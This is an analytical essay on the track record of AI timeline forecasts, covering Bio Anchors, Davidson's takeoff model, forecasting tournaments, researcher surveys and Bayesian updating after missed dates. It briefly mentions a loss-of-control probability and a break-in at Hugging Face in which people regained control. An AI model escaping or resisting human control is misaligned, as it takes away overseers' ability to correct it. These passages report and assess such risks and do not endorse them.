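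Others think AI could advance that fast while the economy changes much less. In 2025 Matthew Barnett predicted that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until around 2029, but he did not expect US output to grow by more than 15% in any year up to then, or the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by more than half. Guive Assadi saw a less than 30% chance that US unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. Their thresholds are so high that a severe disruption could fall short of all of them. But both specified a statistic and a period, which Mostaque did not do in his prediction about programmers.

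## Did models, surveys and forecasting contests do better than public predictions?

Models, surveys and forecasting contests did better than public predictions mainly on questions about the next year, such as how well AI would score on a test. Over longer periods they also made large mistakes. Most of the failed predictions in Taylor's lists expected progress too early, while organised forecasts from 2020 to 2022 mostly expected AI to gain abilities years later than it did.

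The errors in an organised forecast are at least easier to trace than those of someone who posts "AGI next year" without giving any reasoning. If a model has a wrong input, one can correct it and see how far the predicted date moves.

### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on AI timelines, usually called Bio Anchors. She shared it as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux", but many AI safety researchers used it.

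Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains her method.

She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. People can count that in very different ways, and she gave each a weight. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation:

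| What the estimate is based on | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-like model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
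| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The three rows for brain-sized networks differ in how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. "Short" means up to about 17 minutes, "medium" up to 12 days, and "long" up to 32 years.

Cotra then estimated how quickly these amounts would become affordable:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, a gain of 1.26 to 1.41 times a year.
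- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, a gain of 1.32 times a year.
- Spending on the largest training runs would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, or 1.41 times a year, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

Multiplied together, these factors make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. Combining that growth with the weighted estimates gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

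A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same date. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's estimates was therefore almost twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes

12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years

With *g* = 2.5, this is about 30 years, so counting from 2020 gives 2050. The close match is partly luck, because the full model also includes the early rise in spending and several limits on later growth.

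### The input that was wrong

Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Scott Alexander uses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Each year, computing power grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. Alexander writes that Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but this seems to be a slip, since 3.6 is the measured growth in computing power alone.

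| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra assumed | 2.5-fold | 30.2 |
| Actual computing power, with no progress in algorithms | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Computing power as assumed, actual progress in algorithms | 5.6-fold | 16.0 |
| Actual | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Cotra's largest error was in predicting how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200% a year. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because she thought researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear measures of success.

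That adjustment was a mistake, but removing it would not have been enough. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68% a year. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between an easy task, where people have already found most of the gains, and a hard one. The image test was an easy task. Cotra had written that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about" algorithmic progress.

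The model's strangest part, its use of biological comparisons, did much less harm. At the growth rate Cotra assumed, a tenfold error in the estimate of the computation needed moves the date by only two and a half years. Alexander notes that removing every biological estimate except the most plausible one barely changes the result. Critics who mocked the comparison of AI with the nervous systems of ancient worms were therefore mostly attacking something that made little difference. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem by pointing out that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

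Bio Anchors forecast AGI in 2052, which is still 26 years away, so it is too early to call that date wrong. But the growth rate it assumed was wrong, and the model was overconfident. It put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about 8%, largely because, as Marius Hobbhahn complained, it used single values for very uncertain quantities. The model would have given early dates more weight if Cotra had allowed for algorithms improving by anywhere from 30% to 200% a year. In 2022, she moved her own median to 2040.

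### Davidson's feedback loop

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include AI's help with AI research. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks involved in improving software and chips, which makes effective compute grow faster. AI that earns money also attracts more investment.

The result depends heavily on how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all tasks than one that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's central estimate was 10,000 times as much. He estimated that full automation would require a training run of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so steady growth of 2.5 times a year would have reached that level only in the late 2040s. With the feedback from AI automation included, his median was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Alexander gives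 for Bio Anchors.

Ten years is a fairly small change for such an important addition, because AI speeds up research very little until it can do most of the work. The loop therefore mainly shortens the last few years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, and to become far superhuman within another year.

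In February 2025 John Crox updated the model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Crox made two changes:

| Version | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | About 2040 |
| With Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a new estimate of what AI could already do | 2032 |
| With both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for limits on spending and tried a range of assumptions, which gave dates from 2026 to 2035 and an average of 2030.

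About half of the move to 2030 came from Crox's judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, though Alexander attributes the move to Epoch's growth figures. That judgement cut the estimated computation needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000, and Crox admitted that it was hard to ground in data. If 2.5% is too high, the forecast date should be later, even with the correct growth rates.

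Some of Crox's nearer expectations can already be checked. In the most aggressive scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which clearly won't happen. The central scenario was more accurate on technology and revenue. It projected that leading AI companies' revenue would grow between 3-fold and 10-fold in 2025, and the combined revenue of three of them grew about 4.8-fold. It also projected that AI would be able to do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August is consistent with that, though it measures something different. Crox also expected mass layoffs in some industries that year, with employers openly blaming AI. American payroll data up to June showed no widespread job losses.

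Other modellers kept the approach but replaced the biological comparisons. Epoch estimated the computation needed from how language models improve with scale, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports its median as 2036. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons instead, according to Lifland and colleagues. These models start from better data about AI, but they can still underestimate the speed of progress. In August 2026, the fastest version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's findings implied three months later.

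### The benchmark contest of 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who later made the 2030 forecast about combinatorics theorems, ran a contest with the forecasting company Hypermind. Skilled forecasters predicted the best AI scores on two tests in June 2022. MATH contains competition problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, gives the results:

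| Test | Score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters, and believed most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did. MATH's creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger.

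A year later Steinhardt forecast the scores for July 2023, and this time both results fell near the middle of his range. The MATH score was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU score at his 66th.

Steinhardt's longer forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), was still too slow. He gave AI only an even chance of beating the median mathematics professor by 2030, but the Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. That month, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very advanced mathematics, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025.

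Neither result exactly matches the comparison Steinhardt described, but his test is probably much easier than these achievements, because most professors who tried to prove a random theorem in combinatorics would be working outside their speciality. After a year of surprises, Steinhardt seems to have corrected his expectations for the following year, but not for the next seven years.

### The 2022 tournament

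The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, was much broader. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and then revised their forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

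| Outcome | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the people with the best general forecasting records were further off. Both groups also expected far more progress than occurred in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

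Both groups did worse at forecasting the cost of training AI. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100–180 million. By early 2025, Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5 had cost about $400 million to train. A commenter who checked the tournament's full report found that the experts had started with much higher figures and became less accurate when they lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters.

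Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but did not clearly beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about rare events and slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas, so these results don't show that continuing the trend would have predicted AI best.

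*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups of participants substantially outperformed educated members of the public. But participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. An accurate forecast of 2025 MMLU scores therefore gives little reason to trust the same person's estimate of the risk from superintelligence.

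### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach more specialists than contests do, but most respondents have no training in forecasting and nothing to lose by being wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she put the same questions to a new group. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events up to 2023 and found that the first group had done remarkably well. Six milestones had come earlier than the group's median dates, six had come later or had not yet happened, and only one result was outside the group's 90% range.

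The 2022 group was much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median dates and none came later. Some of them had already happened when the researchers answered. Here are the median dates for five milestones:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
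| Answer questions that have no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By September 2026 |

Questions about milestones that AI had already reached may have confused the researchers surveyed. But they had also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT met those about three months after the survey closed. They predicted the order of milestones poorly too, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the actual one.

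Alexander suspects that whenever people are asked, they pick a delay that sounds reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task or fifty for a very hard one. If everyone always says "six years", the answer will look brilliant when given six years before the event and foolish when given a month before. The survey answers partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had always given the same delay.

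The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In 2016 Grace asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so the 77-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

The 2016 survey also did well only on milestones that its respondents expected fairly soon. Its date for proving important mathematical theorems was about 40 years too late. The 2022 survey's date was still 11 years too late, even though researchers answered it only four years before the milestone was reached.

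### The 2025 survey

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions for the end of that year from 421 people, and Epoch AI analysed them. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The participants therefore resembled the people who made bold public predictions much more than the researchers in Grace's surveys.

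| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
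| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and wrong by 7 to 20 percentage points on the other tests. This was impressive, since AI had to improve enormously to reach even the lower forecasts. Some respondents had an advantage, though, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

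The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Even people who expected extremely capable AI within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

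They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. Some expected job losses and safety concerns to make AI a leading political issue, but this did not happen in 2025.

The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for models acting autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to show much.

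People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch suggests one reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland disagree in this way. Erdil expects benchmark scores to rise quickly but thinks they are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers, so a survey of test scores cannot show whether he or Lifland is right.

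### How Cotra graded herself

Cotra came third in the survey and later graded her own answers in Planned Obsolescence. She was somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, but the figure in her source was $30.5 billion. She noted that her errors were the reverse of the usual complaint that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate AI's usefulness.

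Several of her forecasts for the end of 2026 can nearly be graded. She was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Navier–Stokes proof almost certainly makes this forecast wrong, which would give her a Brier score of 0.64. A strict grader who accepted Tristan Buckmaster's account of where the method came from might argue that the proof was not "from scratch".

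Cotra also expected METR's longest reported time horizon by then to be 24 hours at a 50% success rate. Naam's extrapolation put the best model's September horizon at 26.7 hours even at the much harder 80% level, so 24 hours looks too low. But her question is about what METR reports, and horizons that long are hard to measure.

She gave a 10% chance that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and see its progress slow by less than a quarter. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this will not happen by the end of December. She put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control at 0.5%. The break-in at Hugging Face does not count, because people regained control. She underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, but did not expect the most extreme outcomes within the year.

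### A scenario written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo used a different method in *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, four years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. He described each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, so that the events of one year had to follow from those of the year before. He gave no probabilities and presented the scenario as one way things might go.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

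| Year | Predictions | Wrong | Partly correct or ambiguous | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2023 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| All three years | 35 | 7 | 9 | 19 |

The table corrects an addition mistake that a commenter found in the original totals. Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of the predictions overall, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. One of his best predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evaluator also praised his prediction that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover their training costs within a year or so.

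Some of Kokotajlo's worst predictions were that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, and that many new factories would end the chip shortage. The evaluator thought he had been more accurate about technology than about society and, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

The evaluator spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so another person might have reached a noticeably different total. The total also depends on what counts as a prediction, since "The hype is building" is much easier to get right than a number. And people graded this scenario partly because it had a reputation for being accurate, while few would bother to grade a forgotten one from the same year. Still, it was written more than a year before ChatGPT, and it described the following three years far better than the forecasters in Steinhardt's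 contest described just the next year.

### Comparing the methods

The results depend more on the kind of question and how far ahead it looks than on whether the forecast came from a model, a survey or a contest:

| Question | Years ahead | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 1 | 2021 contest | Far too slow |
| Test scores | 1 | Steinhardt in 2022; 2025 survey | Mostly close |
| Test scores and olympiad gold | Up to 3 | 2022 tournament | Too slow |
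| AI companies' revenue | 1 | 2025 survey | About half the true figure |
| Public concern | 1 | 2025 survey | Too high |
| Growth of effective compute | About 5 | Cotra; Davidson | Far too slow |
| Course of the industry | 1 to 3 | Kokotajlo | Just over half right |
| Publishable theorems | 4 and 10 | Surveys of researchers | 11 and 40 years late |

Organised forecasts of test scores improved between 2021 and 2025, probably because forecasters had watched scores jump and had longer trends to extend. There is much less evidence of improvement on longer-range questions. Few of those have answers yet, so forecasters have had less chance to learn from them.

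This table can't fairly be compared directly with Taylor's lists, because contest organisers choose questions with clear answers, while public predictions attract attention by being bold. Two events allow a fairer comparison, because both organised forecasts and public predictions covered them.

Everyone did badly at forecasting whether AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. Yudkowsky, whom many people consider an extremist, did best, with a Brier score of 0.71 or better (lower is better). The tournament's experts scored 0.84, Christiano 0.85, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, 0.95.

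The other is the Millennium Prize problem, which McLau gave AI a 60% chance of solving in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert also gave 60%, but for AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. The experts' Brier score of 0.16 is better than McLau's 0.36. Yet the solution came only eight months after McLau's deadline, and the experts gave a 40% chance that it would take over 14 years longer than it did. A distant deadline can hide how slow a forecast was, because the score is the same whether the event comes in the first year or the last.

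Neither event shows that bold individuals generally forecast better. Yudkowsky and McLau were forecasting mathematics, where AI has beaten almost everyone's expectations, and bold predictions about jobs in the same years failed. Relying on the experts for jobs and the enthusiasts for mathematics would have worked well, but knowing in advance which group to trust on each subject was much harder.

### Where long-range expert forecasts stand

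Experts who answer surveys still expect AGI much later than the AI companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

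The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it does not. If the medians are treated as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. It would reach 50% only around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. By comparison, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, a broadly similar standard, before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows the work.

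The panel's members were also predicting what other members would agree on, which is not quite the same as predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an error in how it had presented an earlier question of this kind, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's report* criticises the institute for making people choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option for "none of these".

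Answers to a near-term question in the 2026 survey suggest that experts may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If Naam's extrapolation is roughly right, AI passed eight hours within about four months of the survey.

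A panellist could underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right about 2050, because AI may take decades to match professionals in every office job, as Erdil argues it will. Some panellists may also have changed their minds since the survey, which came before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's investigation of Anthropic. Their views had changed little in the nine months before the survey. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, where electricity is an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

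One of the tournament's questions will test the long-range views sooner. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score on the question will be 0.98 and the experts' will be 0.83.

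## How should a missed date change one's view, and how can AI forecasts be made better?

A missed date should count heavily against a view that made the event likely by then, and only slightly against one that spread the probability over many years. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, the new odds between two views equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability of what happened under the first view to its probability under the second.

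Suppose someone starts 2024 undecided between a fast view, on which takeoff has a 20% chance of happening in any year, and a slow view, on which it has 2%. Two years pass without a takeoff. The chance of that was 0.8² = 64% on the fast view and 0.98² = 96% on the slow one, so the probability of the fast view falls from 50% to

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.96) = 40%

If we replace the fast view with a confident one that put 70% on takeoff within those two years, and so 30% on no takeoff, the probability of the confident view falls to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.96) = 24%. Anyone who had been certain of takeoff in that period would have to give up the view after a single miss.

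Two years without takeoff lower the broad forecast only slightly. Suppose we start by giving equal odds to a fast view, in which takeoff has a 20% chance of happening each year, and a slow view, in which it has a 2% chance. The overall chance of takeoff in any one year is then 11% at the start and 9.2% after two years without it. It would take about eleven such years to bring the probability that the fast view is right below 10%.

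A missed date is also only one piece of evidence. If another finding is 1.5 times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one, it offsets the evidence from the two quiet years and returns the odds to even. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic may well be that strong. A forecaster can therefore miss one date and still have good reason to move the next one earlier.

### Can a miss make next year more likely?

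When a predicted date passes without the event, the chance of it happening in the coming year can rise, even as the chance of it happening at all goes down. So Musk was not necessarily dodging when he said in 2025 that superintelligence would come that year or else "next year for sure", though it sounded that way.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this with a lost letter in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. The letter is in a desk with probability 80%, and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. This is equivalent to having ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked, with the letter certainly in one of the ten. Each empty drawer leaves fewer places to look, but the locked drawers make up a growing share of those that remain.

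The same reasoning applies to someone who, at the start of 2023, was 80% sure that AGI would arrive by the end of 2030 and thought each of the eight years equally likely. The locked drawers stand for AGI arriving after 2030 or never.

| Years without AGI | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Chance of AGI next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 71% | 14% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

After three misses, this person should be a little more hopeful about next year and a little less hopeful overall, but the arithmetic does not justify saying "for sure".

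A quiet year raises the chance of takeoff in the next year only if the forecaster has a reason to expect it within a certain window, such as a belief that spending on chips will hit a limit around 2030. Without such a reason, as in the example of the fast and slow views, each quiet year lowers the chance for the next year too.

Most people cannot do this in their heads. When Falk and colleagues asked students for numbers, none got the original desk problem right. Eighteen of 54 solved the version with locked drawers, but none of them could then solve the same problem about waiting for a bus. Many assumed that the probability stays the same however long one searches. People do better when they only have to judge whether an absence means anything, according to two experiments in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*.

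It also matters when one starts counting. In a 2012 calculation, quoted in a note to the online edition of Falk and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Salamon counted 56 years without human-level AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field began. If such AI had had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of waiting that long would have been only 0.3%. At 1% a year, the wait would have been unsurprising. But they noted that a later starting point gives a different result, and few people think the chance in 1960 was the same as it is now.

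### Why lists of failures mislead

Taylor collects predictions by setting an email reminder for the date each one falls due. This works for a post saying "AGI next year" but not for one saying "AGI isn't coming soon", which gives no date.

A commenter on *2023 in AI predictions* objected that "tons of people" were predicting long timelines and nobody was recording them. Taylor replied that long timelines seemed like the default, so they didn't stand out, while people nearby kept making specific, falsifiable claims about short ones, "so there's a selection effect". The commenter answered that several distinguished experts had made a highly falsifiable forecast by putting AGI by 2027 below 1%, and that collecting one side's forecasts could introduce a bias. Taylor had found no dated predictions by well-known sceptics in a quick search, so Taylor asked for some and added the ones that people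 suggested.

Both had a point. A probability below 1% by a named year belongs on any such list, but many sceptics never gave one.

A complete list of forecasts would still mislead for a while, because the earliest dates come due first. If 100 forecasters in 2023 had named years from 2024 to 2043, five for each year, and AGI arrived in 2033, their forecasts would be centred almost exactly on the right year. But by the end of 2025 only ten forecasts would have come due, and all ten would have been too early. The 50 forecasts for years after 2033 would also be wrong, but nobody could know that until AGI arrived.

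The failed forecasts for 2024 and 2025 are good evidence against the people who made them, but poor evidence that AI forecasts in general predict events too early. Measuring that tendency requires choosing the forecasters and questions before anyone knows the answers. The surveys and contests that did this mostly found that AI gained abilities sooner than forecasters expected.

### Motives

People often dismiss a forecast by pointing to what the forecaster stands to gain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists accusations that forecasters routinely face, including that they put AGI late enough that nobody can check, and that they put it early enough that they would live forever themselves. A theory of motives that can explain any date is little help in judging a forecast, but some of the specific suspicions can be tested.

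Fundraising is the most obvious motive for forecasting early dates. AI companies need investors, and they forecast much earlier dates than outside experts do. Money could explain the gap, but so could insiders knowing more. In August 2026, Anthropic's published estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work was lower than its private one, which doesn't fit a simple story of hype. A higher figure might have impressed investors, but it would also have brought the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

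Most of the evidence about attention concerns which forecasts spread. Taylor's lists can show that bold claims are easy to notice, but they can't show that anyone exaggerated to get attention.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025, even though they want AI companies to slow down and an earlier date would have served that cause better. Campaigners who chose dates to raise alarm should be reluctant to do this.

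There is some evidence that forecasters face pressure in the other direction, to look sober. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra recalls that when she published her forecasts in January, several people whose views she respects told her they were probably somewhat too bullish. By August she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In the 2022 tournament, experts lowered their estimates of training costs after talking to superforecasters, which made the estimates less accurate. Caution can also spread between forecasters, though neither case proves that anyone was protecting a reputation.

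If a forecaster has a motive to predict an early or late date, that is a good reason to ask for exact terms or a bet, but we can't use it to work out how many years to add to the forecast or subtract from it.

### Moving definitions

Taylor wrote in *2025 in AI predictions* that "AGI" was becoming a less useful term as time went on. The statements collected there show why. All of these date from 2025:

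| Forecaster | What counts as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| David Patterson | AI that can do all jobs | "Zero chance" of missing the end of 2026 |
| Andrew Critch | AI that can replace people, more cheaply, in most jobs, weighted by power | 75% by the end of 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI that could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew | Probably 3 to 5 years |
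| Andrew Ng | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can | "Decades away or longer" |

Hassabis and Ng may disagree less than their dates suggest, since an AI could make one great discovery and still fail at many ordinary tasks. Kevin Roose avoided much of the problem by predicting that at least one company would *claim* to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check whether a company has made that claim, although making it would be little evidence that it was true.

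Changing a definition once the result is known is worse than having different definitions from the start. Both sceptics and enthusiasts do it. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes people who said that language models had reached a plateau, saw reasoning models pass it, and then said the real limit was somewhere else. Carlini, a computer security researcher, had done something similar around 2021, when he was sure that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks doubters to commit in advance to a specific threshold that would change their minds if AI crossed it.

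A forecaster can still improve a definition, as long as they disclose the change. Cotra originally forecast when a company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by no more than a quarter. She later preferred to ask when the company would be better off losing those staff than losing the AI, and she explained the switch in a footnote, so readers can see that the two milestones are close but not identical.

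### Do false alarms justify ignoring the next one?

One version of the argument is that safety advocates worried about models trained with 10²³ FLOP and then 10²⁴ FLOP, and those models were fine, so there is no reason to listen to their worries about 10²⁵ now.

Alexander answers in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient concludes the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

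How much trust a warner should lose depends on how strong the warnings were. Start with even odds between a warner and someone who thinks there is no risk at all, and let three steps pass safely:

| Risk the warner claimed at each step | Probability that the warner is right, after three safe steps |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

Repeated false alarms are a very good reason to ignore someone who was nearly certain each time, but almost no reason to ignore someone who gave a 2% chance.

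The drug example also shows that the next step can be more dangerous even after a longer record of safety, because the danger grows with the dose. Suppose the warner claims a risk of 1% at the first step and doubles it at each step after that. After four safe steps, the probability that the warner is right has fallen only from 50% to 46%. But the claimed risk at the fifth step is 16%, so the overall chance of disaster at that step is about 7%, compared with 0.5% at the first.

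This works only if there is an independent reason to think the risk is rising. Alexander contrasts the drug with a pundit who announces before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. Nothing makes that more likely with each election, so the pundit deserves less trust after every miss. For AI, Alexander argues that it would be very surprising if systems never became able to do serious harm, however capable they got. That is a fair reason to expect some increase in risk, but it doesn't establish how steep the increase is or at what level systems become dangerous. Someone who warns that the risk is growing, without ever saying by how much, could be wrong forever and not lose any trust.

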